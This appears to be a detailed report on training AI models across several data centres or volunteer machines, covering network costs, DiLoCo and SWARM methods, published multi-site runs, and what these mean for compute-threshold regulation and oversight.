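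This parts list is incomplete. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes what a long route needs besides fibre, including an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometres and transponders, which convert signals between the data centre's equipment and the long-distance fibre. Epoch AI left amplifiers out of the total but estimated them separately at $2.4 million to $4.8 million. With 120 fibre pairs, that is a few hundred dollars per pair at each amplifier station, which looks low.

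Epoch AI's list omits transponders and other optical transceivers. The ring would need about 345,000 of them at 800 gigabits per second each. At an assumed price of $10,000 apiece, they would add almost $3.5 billion and bring the network to about 4 percent of the construction cost. The claim of "under 1 percent" is therefore doubtful, but even if the true share were ten times higher, the network would be cheap compared with the data centres it connects.

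### Bandwidth first, latency later

In Epoch AI's design, sending the data takes almost nine-tenths of the synchronisation time, which the company can shorten by buying more bandwidth. Ten times the bandwidth would cut the total from 216 milliseconds to 43. The delay in the fibre would exceed the time spent sending data only above 48 petabits per second.

Patel and colleagues nonetheless expect latency to be the limit in the long run. Most of the cost of a land cable goes to permits and digging, so 1,000 fibre pairs cost only slightly more than 200. Latency can't be reduced to a comparable extent, because the speed of light limits it. According to Microsoft's *How hollow core fiber is accelerating AI*, light travels 47 percent faster in hollow-core fibre, which carries it through air instead of glass. That would reduce the 24 milliseconds to about 16.

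A simulation at Corning, which makes optical fibre, gave a far more pessimistic result for distance. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to calculate the time for each message when a GPT-3 model was trained on 8,192 GPUs in two data centres. With H100 chips and ordinary fibre, training took about 26 times as long at 1,000 kilometres as at 300 metres. In a smaller configuration, doubling the bandwidth improved efficiency by less than one percentage point.

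The results differ mainly because the sites wait more often in the Corning simulation, where data centres exchange gradients layer by layer, in many separate messages, each subject to the delay. Epoch AI counts the delay once per batch. If its 23 sites made 100 exchanges per batch, one after another, the delay alone would take 2.4 seconds, half the time available. Layer-by-layer exchange works well inside a building because chips can communicate while they calculate, but engineers with a 1,000-kilometre link would have good reason to bundle the messages. The simulation is better evidence that existing training software would need changes than that distance rules out training.

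### Why a company would still choose one campus

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get the power. Long links add more things that can break, and spreading the run across sites makes it harder to schedule work and save progress. The company would have to deal with permits, regulators and labour markets in many places, and get permission to lay fibre across state lines. It would also be betting that training methods won't change, since a new method might need more communication than the ring could handle. One campus could run that method as well as any that works on the ring.

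The main argument for splitting training across sites is limited electricity. The largest spare capacity Epoch AI found at any one power plant was about 800 megawatts, and American grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts. Epoch AI therefore expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and several linked sites for projects above ten gigawatts.

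No calculation of this kind shows that the run would work. Epoch AI assumed that engineers had solved how to coordinate the chips within each site, which is a large assumption when sites average 160,000 GPUs each. Patel and colleagues point out that one chip running 10 percent slow makes the whole run 10 percent slower. The formula does not account for slow or broken chips.

### What an overseer would see

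Distance therefore adds fairly little to a rich owner's costs, and smaller runs need much less than 6 petabits per second. For example, the company with 40,000 H100s at each of three sites, which would have escaped the cluster definition in Executive Order 14110, might train a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. In 50 days the chips could process about 150 trillion tokens. With DeepSeek-V4's largest batch, the company would have 2.7 seconds for each update. To keep synchronisation within 5 percent on a 3,000-kilometre ring, it would need links of about 260 terabits per second, which six pairs of fibre can carry. It might not have to lay new cable, since unused fibre is plentiful in most American cities, according to Patel and colleagues. Microsoft repurposed cable it had bought years earlier for some of the 120,000 miles of dedicated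 fibre described in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

The 10-gigawatt design would be much harder to overlook. Its smallest site has a peak speed of about 5.5 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, more than five times the order's limit for a single cluster. The owner could not use the same method to split the run among very small sites, because every site on the ring has to pass on gradients for the whole model, however few chips it has. By Epoch AI's figures for network ports, a site needs more than 400 racks, drawing about 80 megawatts, just to serve its two links. Special network hardware could halve that. Epoch AI considered designs with more than 1,000 sites, which would need a different way of communicating, and saw little benefit in them, "except perhaps for concealing them".

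Small contributors can't get around the bandwidth limit by laying private cables. With ordinary data parallelism, their home connections are too slow to train a large model, however many people join. An overseer who relies on that limit is assuming that the algorithm won't change. Epoch AI thinks that existing methods of reducing communication, used together, could probably make training at the scale of the largest models technically feasible over the internet. It considers the number of chips that volunteers could bring together a more serious obstacle than bandwidth.

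## Experiments on training with infrequent synchronisation

Sites connected by slow links can each train their own copy of the model for several batches before combining the copies, instead of exchanging gradients after every batch. The idea goes back to at least 1993. Researchers call it local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters. When the data sit on many people's devices, they call it federated learning. The copies diverge while they train separately, so most earlier work synchronised them at least every 20 steps.

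In *DiLoCo* (short for "distributed low-communication"), Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) lengthened the interval between synchronisations to 500 steps for small language models. Most later work builds on their method.

### How DiLoCo works

All sites start a round with the same parameters, θ. Each then trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the text, using an ordinary training algorithm (the inner optimiser). At the end, site *m* has parameters θ*ₘ* and sends the difference between them and the starting point. With *M* sites, the average difference is

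Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ*ₘ*)] / *M*, counting up to *m* = *M*.

A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. Simply subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the copies. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a fading total, *v*, of the changes from earlier rounds:

*v* ← 0.9 × *v* + Δ

θ ← θ − η × (Δ + 0.9 × *v*)

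Here η is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the update. Every site receives the new θ and starts the next *H* steps from there.

In a simple example, two sites train a model with one parameter, which starts at 0. The best value for site A's data is 4 and for site B's is 8, and each local step moves a site's copy of the parameter halfway to that site's best value. With *H* = 2, A's copy goes to 2 and then 3, and B's to 4 and then 6. The differences are −3 and −6, so Δ is −4.5. Plain averaging would put the shared parameter at 4.5 after this round and about 5.6 after the next, approaching the best compromise, 6. With momentum and η = 0.4, the parameter goes to 3.4 and then to 6.3, overshooting the best compromise. Momentum doesn't help in this small example, but with real language models Douillard and colleagues got much better results from it than from plain averaging.

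A small change to the example shows the drawback of long intervals. Suppose errors at site B count three times as much, which moves the best compromise to 7. Sites that combined their gradients after every step would reach it. If each site instead trained until it reached its own best value, the copies would be at 4 and 8 every time they synchronised, and their average would stay at 6. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where the longer the copies train apart, the less their average change resembles the update that frequent synchronisation would have produced.

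### The first results

In their main experiment of 2023, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, then made eight copies and trained those for 64,000 steps with only 128 exchanges. They sorted the text by subject so that each copy read different material, which should have made the copies harder to combine. They scored the result by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better).

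DiLoCo, using eight groups of machines at once, reached 15.02 (lower is better). Ordinary training with the same computation and an eightfold batch reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. Spending the same computation on eight times as many small steps gave the best result, 14.72, but would have taken eight times as long.

Raising *H* from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Adding copies helped less and less. Training with 16 copies reached a perplexity of 14.91, while 64 copies used four times the computation and reached 14.96. Some of that inefficiency may not come from DiLoCo, because 64 copies process 64 batches at once, and very large batches are inefficient in ordinary training too.

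The startup Prime Intellect repeated the work in *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) and extended it to a model with 1.1 billion parameters and four copies. The company reported that the run with *H* = 125 nearly matched ordinary training with the same amount of computation, while the run with *H* = 500 had not caught up by the end. It concluded that long intervals and large batches needed more work.

### What extra copies cost

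Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, made the most systematic comparison. They trained models of seven sizes, up to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight copies, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. They then used the fitted trends to choose settings for two larger models, with up to four copies. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter and synchronised the copies every 30 steps. The table gives the loss (the error in predicting unseen text) for four of the sizes.

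| Parameters | Ordinary training | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not trained |

These percentages look negligible, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that a small difference can be expensive to make up. Charles and colleagues fitted the formula

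*L* ≈ 19.2 × *N*^(−0.0985) × *M*^(0.0116)

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *M* the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight raises the loss by 2.4 percent. To win that back, a developer needs a model about 28 percent larger. Since the amount of text grows with the model, the computation rises by the square of that, to about 1.6 times. Epoch AI put the cost at 1.5 times.

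Both figures are averages over model sizes. The same arithmetic applied to the measured losses, this time with ordinary training as the baseline, gives a factor of 2.2 for eight copies of the smallest model and 1.25 for eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. For four copies at 10 billion parameters, the penalty is about 6 percent, which a company with a few big sites would hardly notice.

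The penalty is less certain to keep shrinking than Charles and colleagues suggest. With four copies, it stayed at about 0.3 percent of the loss as models grew from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters. The settings for the larger models came from a formula rather than tuning, so the comparison at those sizes is rougher.

Estimates for thousands of volunteers are all extrapolations. Epoch AI "naively" extended its figure to 10,000 nodes and found that training would need six times as much computation as centralised training. The fitted formula gives almost nine times as much. Both estimates are based on experiments with at most eight copies of the model, so the real penalty could easily lie outside that range.

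Charles and colleagues also varied *H*, the number of training steps between synchronisations, from 1 to 300. Loss was highest at *H* = 1. Above that, it rose with *H*, but less so in larger models. DiLoCo also worked well with large batches, which helps when sites are far apart. By their fit, the best batch size roughly doubles when the number of model copies increases from one to eight.

### Sending less at a time

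The original DiLoCo communicates rarely, but when it does, it sends the entire model at once while all the machines wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to the method.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers and synchronises these in turn. For example, with two fragments, each synchronised every 100 steps (*H* = 100), the sites exchange the first after steps 100 and 200 and the second after steps 150 and 250. In a 24-layer model, this cuts the peak load on the link to an eighth. Training continues while a fragment is in transit, and each site merges the result a few steps later. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent, so latency between cities matters very little. The sites compress each value to four bits before sending it, but the receiving machines add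 the values at full precision.

They tested the combination on a model with one billion parameters, using two copies and 250 billion tokens and synchronising each fragment every 100 steps. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data and the new method exchanged 11, and both ended with a loss of 2.45. With four copies, the loss was 2.47. On an idealised link of one gigabit per second, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the new method less than nine, almost seven of them spent computing. Their largest model, with four billion parameters, reached a loss of 2.26 with the new method and 2.25 with ordinary training.

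Quantisation compresses data by reducing the precision of numbers. Another form of compression, sparsification, sends only some of the values, usually the largest. In the tests, quantising values to four bits did no measurable harm, while dropping values made the model clearly worse, especially when the values to drop were chosen at random.

Many compression schemes limit the information they lose by using error feedback, which stores whatever a message left out and adds it to the next one. For example, a site might have a change of 0.4 to report every round but be able to send only whole numbers. If it simply rounded, it would send 0 every time. With error feedback, it sends 0 in the first round and carries over 0.4. In the second round it has 0.8, so it sends 1 and carries over −0.2. After five rounds it has sent a total of 2, which is correct. Epoch AI describes several methods that combine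 such techniques, including SparseLoCo, which the Covenant-72B project adopted for a much larger model.

Further reductions in communication seem possible. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval between synchronisations during training and communicates 27 percent less often than DiLoCo in pretraining, with similar performance. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) does not require the sites' parameters to match exactly. The sites mix their parameters without a full global exchange and keep the remaining differences small.

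### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to keep pace with one another, so one broken machine can delay the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), published by Google in April, removes this dependence. It divides the chips into independent groups, called learners, which each have their own copy of the model and never wait for each other. A central synchroniser collects one fragment of the model at a time from the learners, merges their versions and sends the result back.

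The synchroniser needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, the quorum, which can be as low as one. A learner that processed more text gets more weight in the merge, and one that has stopped gets none. A learner that returns after a long break copies the current model from a working one.

A quorum of one has a drawback when the learners run at different speeds, because the synchroniser may merge only one version at a time. Google tested this with eight learners on two types of chip. Waiting for all eight kept the chips usefully busy 84 percent of the time. With a quorum of one, this rose to 100 percent, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period, in which the synchroniser waits for more reports as long as no learner is idle, raised the score to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

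In the paper, Google simulated hardware failures, assuming that each chip fails about once a year. Among 2.4 million chips, that means a failure every 13 seconds. The table shows the share of chip time that goes into useful training steps. After a failure, an "elastic" run can pause to reorganise and then continue on the remaining machines.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
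|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| 1, elastic | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 4, elastic | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 16, elastic | 99% | 96% | 86% |

The improvement arises because a failure interrupts only the learner it hits, so sixteen learners with 2.4 million chips between them do about as well as one learner with 150,000. The pattern is believable, but the exact percentages depend on the assumed failure rate and restart time, and the real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. The announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 88 percent with 27 percent for ordinary training on 1.2 million chips without elasticity. Ordinary training with elasticity is a fairer comparison and reaches 58 percent.

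Google trained real models under simulated failures by dropping the share of each batch that the failed chips would have processed. A model with five billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 69.7 for an elastic version of ordinary training. On image tests it scored 58.6, against 59.4. A separate comparison without failures used models with two, five and nine billion parameters. Their text scores were within a point of those from ordinary training, but their image scores were lower at all three sizes, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Longer training reversed the image result for the smallest model. Compression to four bits per value raised the loss by 0.09 percent, while compression to two bits raised it by 32 percent.

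### Bandwidth between regions

Google also used a simulation to calculate how fast the links between eight data centres must be to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, for a model with five billion parameters and one-second training steps. Ordinary training needs 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3, or 0.84 with four-bit values.

The company also trained a 12-billion-parameter model over real long-distance links, with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. According to Douillard, the links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can supply. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower.

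Transfer time explains most of the difference. At 16 bits per value, a full exchange of gradients among eight sites sends 336 gigabits over each link, which takes 67 seconds at 5 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo sends a twenty-fourth of the model per step, which takes less than three seconds, while the chips keep computing.

The paper calls this a "somewhat contrived comparison", since anyone planning ordinary training at several sites would arrange for faster links. The comparison is weak evidence that ordinary training cannot work over long distances, but good evidence that the new method needs no special network, at least for a model of this size. The reported results of the 12-billion-parameter run concern speed, so the evidence on quality comes from the other experiments.

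Google also let learners join temporarily when spare chips became available. In one test it started with four learners and at times ran sixteen. Training took 38 percent less time for the same total computation, with similar scores. The set of machines working on a model can therefore change from hour to hour.

### Why pipelines suit large models

Every version of DiLoCo requires each site or learner to hold the whole model, and a volunteer with one graphics card can't hold a large one. Pipeline parallelism removes this requirement, but it needs an exchange of data for every portion of text.

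In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) described a "square-cube law": as models grow, sending data between machines takes less time relative to computing. Multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers takes about *n*³ operations, but the result has only *n*² numbers to send. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the computing by eight and the traffic by four, so each machine computes for twice as long per number sent.

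One test placed 12 layers on 12 servers connected at 500 megabits per second. The GPUs were busy 18 percent of the time with the layers of a small model and 82 percent with layers as wide as GPT-3's. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly that of a connection between continents, cut these figures to 3 and 60 percent. Large models tolerate slow links much better, but latency still slows them down because the servers in a pipeline have to communicate constantly. The test measured the speed of 12 layers and did not involve training a model of GPT-3's size.

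The SWARM system copes with unreliable machines by dividing them into groups. The machines in a group all hold the same layers of the model, and each passes its results to any available machine in the next group. If one drops out, the others use another machine from its group. Machines can also move to a group that has too few.

Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model this way for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud GPUs that the provider could take back at any moment. It learned about as well as the same model on 128 stronger GPUs with ordinary data parallelism. In the model's unusual design, many layers shared the same parameters, so it needed as much computation as a model with 13 billion parameters but had only one billion to synchronise. In a separate speed test, the system reached 92 percent of its ideal speed with shared layers and 46 percent with ordinary ones. The square-cube law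 is sound, but the model's design made this demonstration easier.

### How far the tests reach

The largest of these comparisons with ordinary training, by computation, used a Google model with five billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Training it took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the EU threshold and a three-thousandth of California's. The results for larger models in these papers come from simulations of the network. For example, Douillard and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Streaming DiLoCo could keep chips almost fully busy on a model like DeepSeek-V3 with links of 4 gigabits per second, where ordinary training would need 1 terabit per second. The simulation could not test whether such a model would learn equally well.

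The number of copies is a tighter limit. Results with two to eight are consistently good, but Google saw slightly worse scores with sixteen. Most of this evidence also comes from Google, which invented the method. Prime Intellect's replication broadly matches it, but Google's own paper cites a contrary result by Acker and colleagues (2025), whose version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. Google responds that the details of the method matter. This is plausible, but it would also mean that others may not get the same results at the first attempt.

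The method is therefore more promising for a company with a few large sites than for a crowd of volunteers, because the company needs few copies, has fast networks within each site and has the resources to tune the settings.

### What changes for an overseer

Two sites connected by slow links may now be working on the same model. Google's eight learners worked together over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a small fraction of the minimum in Executive Order 14110's definition of a cluster. Each learner would still look like an ordinary training cluster because the links between its own chips are fast, but a rule based on link speed would miss that the clusters belong together.

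The gap in required bandwidth could be just as wide for much larger models, if the method keeps working. The company with 40,000 H100s at each of three sites needed 260-terabit links to train a model of two trillion parameters. About 30 gigabits per second would be enough if it synchronised each fragment every 100 steps at four bits per value and let the transfers run while the chips computed. This estimate extrapolates to a model 200 times larger than any in the comparisons.

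Traffic between the sites would also be harder to interpret. Google made its fragments nearly equal in size and sends one at every step, which replaces large bursts with a small, steady flow. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) goes further by letting a scheduler postpone each exchange while the same machines are busy serving users.

Infrequent synchronisation does not help a developer stay under a limit on total computation, since by the estimates above it usually increases that total slightly. An inspector would also find a complete copy of the model at any site that runs DiLoCo, whereas a machine in a SWARM pipeline holds only a few layers.

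Rerunning part of the training to check a developer's declaration is harder when the result depends on which learner reported first. Google's system can log the order of events and use the log to repeat a run bit for bit. An overseer would need this log as well as the data and the code.

In Google's tests, training continued after whole learners dropped out, and the learners rejoined when they were available again. Closing one site therefore no longer stops the run, which matters for proposals that rely on shutting down a data centre in an emergency. The synchroniser is the one component that all the learners depend on, and it runs on ordinary processors, so a register of AI chips would not show where it is.

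## Training runs observed across several sites

Google was already training its largest model across several data centres in 2023, when researchers had only begun to test DiLoCo. It used the ordinary method of exchanging gradients after every batch, over its own network. Since then, smaller organisations have used DiLoCo and similar methods to train models on machines owned by dozens of different people. Almost everything known about these runs comes from the organisations that carried them out.

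### Google's Gemini models

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes training the largest, Gemini Ultra, on TPUs in multiple data centres. Google grouped the chips into "superpods" of 4,096, according to *Multicluster training*, a technical reference page. It split the model across the chips within each superpod and used data parallelism between superpods. Google's network was fast enough for the superpods to synchronise at every step. Goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, rose from 85 to 97 percent for the largest job as Google got better at recovering from failures.

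Google used the same arrangement for its next generations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous training on several 8,960-chip pods in multiple data centres, with hardware failures interrupting the run several times an hour. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports training across multiple regions at over 90 percent goodput "simply by using data parallelism".

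These reports don't name the sites or give the distances between them, which could be short. In 2024 Patel and colleagues identified two groups of Google campuses that could work together. One has three sites about 15 miles from one another around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and a fourth 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. The other has three sites near Columbus, Ohio. The researchers expected each group to reach about a gigawatt by 2026. Light covers 50 miles of fibre in 0.4 milliseconds, so the distance would barely affect a run within one group. Linking Nebraska to Ohio would be a much better test of long-distance training, and the reports mention multiple regions, which suggests that Google has done something like it.

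Patel and colleagues also expected the leading developers to move towards asynchronous training, in which sites don't wait for each other. Google was still training synchronously a year later. A company with fast private fibre has less reason to accept the small losses in quality that come with synchronising less often.

### Other companies with several sites

*Multicluster training* reports that OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters to train GPT-4.5. The same page quotes an OpenAI paper on power supply, which mentions jobs that fill most of a data centre "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". American grids cover many states, so this gives little idea of how far apart the data centres are.

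Microsoft has described its network in more detail than any training run on it. Dedicated fibre connects its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft's cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, said in 2025 that its wide-area network for AI could join data centres in different regions into one supercomputer and supported up to 400 terabits per second. If a single route can carry all of that, it exceeds the 260 terabits per second that three sites would need to train a two-trillion-parameter model in the ordinary way. Microsoft could also exceed the legal thresholds with one site. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone could perform about 3 × 10^20 useful training operations per second, enough to pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in four days.

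The clearest measurement comes from NVIDIA, which trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 first in one data centre and then across two about 1,000 kilometres apart, in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Both tests used about 3,000 GPUs, split equally between the sites in the second test. Training at two sites ran at over 96 percent of the single-site speed, a loss equivalent to leaving about 120 GPUs idle.

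NVIDIA's software exchanged gradients in three stages. The GPUs in each data centre first added up their gradients locally, leaving each GPU with part of the total. They then exchanged these parts with the other data centre. Finally, each site distributed the combined result among its own GPUs. So only one set of totals had to cross the long link, however many copies of the model each site was training. The software also cut the data into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were still calculating.

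Corning's simulation gave a 26-fold slowdown over the same distance as NVIDIA's test. The test used a much smaller cluster and a different model, but it suggests that better software can avoid most of that slowdown. NVIDIA also measured a delay of 21 milliseconds, rather than the 10 a signal should take to travel 1,000 kilometres of fibre and back, probably because the cable took a longer route and the equipment along it added some delay.

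NVIDIA does not report the link's bandwidth, the test's cost or how long it ran. Without the bandwidth, it is hard to know what another company would need to repeat the test. A short test would reveal little about failures over months of training. The 3,000 GPUs are also few compared with the largest data centres, which by Epoch AI's count hold the equivalent of 300,000 H100s.

Smaller organisations also have fast links between sites. The cloud company WhiteFiber achieved 111.2 terabits per second between two clusters 83 kilometres apart, according to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a connection of 57.6 terabits per second between two data centres 300 kilometres apart, with plans for more than 138 terabits per second in total. Two sites could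 exchange 16-bit gradients for a trillion-parameter model in about 0.14 seconds over the WhiteFiber link and 0.28 seconds over the 300-kilometre connection. On a larger scale, Google Cloud says that its Virgo network can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in a single fabric and can extend over several data centres. None of these network figures shows that anyone has used the links for a large training run.

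In November 2026, Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters across sites much farther apart (some 9,000 miles) and over a much slower link (25 gigabits per second). Signals take about 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre. Sending a full set of 16-bit gradients between sites would take 20 seconds, so a run on such a link has to exchange data rarely or compress it heavily, as the volunteer projects do.

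### Models trained by many contributors

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in 42 days in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) credits 30 contributors, who supplied servers with eight H100s each in North America, Europe and Asia. The run started with four servers, and the number fluctuated, with at most 14 taking part at once. Processing a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 operations. At the reported efficiency, 40 to 47 H100s running for the full 42 days could have done this work, less than half the peak of 112.

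Each server trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before synchronising with the others. The links carried between 0.5 and 4 gigabits per second. The table compares the time spent on exchanges with that of Covenant-72B, a larger project that finished in 2026.

| Run | Training between exchanges | Typical exchange | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, United States only | 38 min | 1.7 min | 96% |
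| INTELLECT-1, United States and Europe | 38 min | 6.4 min | 86% |
| INTELLECT-1, three continents | 38 min | 7.8 min | 83% |
| Covenant-72B | 20 min | 1.2 min | 94.5% |

The percentages don't include every interruption. Every few days a new server joined INTELLECT-1, and the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. Connections also became slow for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring them and rearranged the ring of servers to avoid the worst ones. Once, four of twelve servers dropped out together, which threatened the stability of training, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. The failures that Google simulated were less disruptive.

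INTELLECT-1 was a mediocre model for its size. It scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-13B, which was somewhat larger and trained on the same number of tokens, scored 46.9 percent, and LLaMA-7B scored 35.1 percent. Prime Intellect didn't train a second copy in one data centre, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the method rather than the data. Epoch AI found that the model did about as well overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model from the same period that took a similar amount of computation to train, and concluded that the loss in performance from decentralised training looked modest.

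Covenant AI trained a model seven times larger with contributors it had not approved in advance. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants took part over the whole run, each with eight or more B200 GPUs. No more than 20 contributed to any one update, and the average was 16.9. A typical full round used about 160 GPUs, which would fit in three of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

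The project used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that compresses updates much more. After every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096, using two bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each contribution from about 2,300 gigabits to 16, and error feedback carried the omitted information over to later rounds.

Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average over connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. That time is roughly consistent with the limits if they apply to each of the eight GPUs. If they applied to a whole server, uploading 16 gigabits would take over two minutes, and downloading the contributions of 19 other participants would take ten. With per-GPU limits, a participant needs about 4 gigabits per second of download capacity, far more than a typical home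 connection provides.

Strangers may submit useless work or copy someone else's, so Covenant AI used a program called Gauntlet to score the contributions. Gauntlet tested whether a participant's changes reduced the model's error on a small sample of text. It also checked whether the changes reduced error more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, as they should if the participant had trained on it. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. An average of 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and about seven of those submissions went unused.

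Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. Llama 2 scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 84.3 to 80.6. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models used different data and training recipes. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training text. The run is good evidence that a loose group of participants can produce a competent model of this size, but it doesn't show how much better the same chips would have done in one building.

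### Reinforcement learning on other people's machines

Prime Intellect divided the work differently for its INTELLECT-2 training run. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first reinforcement learning run of its size to be spread around the world. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to each problem, software scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Outside contributors generated the answers and Prime Intellect's own cluster did the training. The contributors only had to download the latest model and send back text, without exchanging gradients.

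Training started from QwQ-32B, an existing Chinese model with 32 billion parameters. Sending each new 62-gigabyte version to contributors took 14 minutes on average, but this caused almost no delay because they could keep working with a slightly older version. After the transfer ended, it took another 22 to 29 minutes to collect enough checked answers for the next update. Training on a batch took 21 or 22 minutes, so neither answer generation nor training sat idle for long.

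The contributors performed 82 percent of the operations, and the central cluster performed the rest. The model improved only slightly. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score for following instructions fell by about two points. Prime Intellect attributes the small improvement partly to QwQ-32B having already had a lot of reinforcement learning. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the work can be divided than of how much outside contributors can improve a good model. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

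### How large decentralised runs could become

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for the leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

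Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, suggests slower growth. By the usual formula it took

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23

operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. The two reports appeared 15 months apart, so this works out at about fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and later projects may be larger. But Covenant-72B still used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4, which came out in 2025, and the leading models have moved on since then.

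Epoch AI used two earlier projects to guess how far decentralised training might grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, a 100-day run would reach about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

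Bitcoin is the more relevant precedent if participants expect to be paid, as they did in Covenant AI's project. The comparison is also more speculative, because Bitcoin automatically rewards miners for work that is very easy to check, while a network that trains models would need someone to keep paying for the results.

Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks had room to grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. That range fits the published settings of Covenant-72B, which imply about 8.5 × 10^16 operations per second with 20 participants. Epoch AI gives a figure ten times higher for the network, 9 × 10^17, but this looks like a slip, since the network could then grow less than threefold before reaching Folding@home's peak. With the lower figure, the network is about 3,500 times slower than Microsoft's Atlanta site, not 300 times as Epoch AI states.

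For legal purposes, when a decentralised training run crosses a compute threshold matters more than when it catches up with the frontier. If the compute used in such runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in the spring of 2027 and California's threshold of 10^26 around the end of that year. With fivefold annual growth, it would pass them in early 2028 and mid-2029. Both projections assume that organisers can keep finding more chips.

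### Few large owners and many small ones

The main obstacle to finding chips for a volunteer training run is who owns them. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. A run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 operations, would take roughly 100,000 H100s, well under 1 percent of that stock, running for 100 days at 30 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. Idle chips could in principle supply this, but large companies own much of the hardware and have little reason to lend it to a volunteer project when they can train more efficiently themselves.

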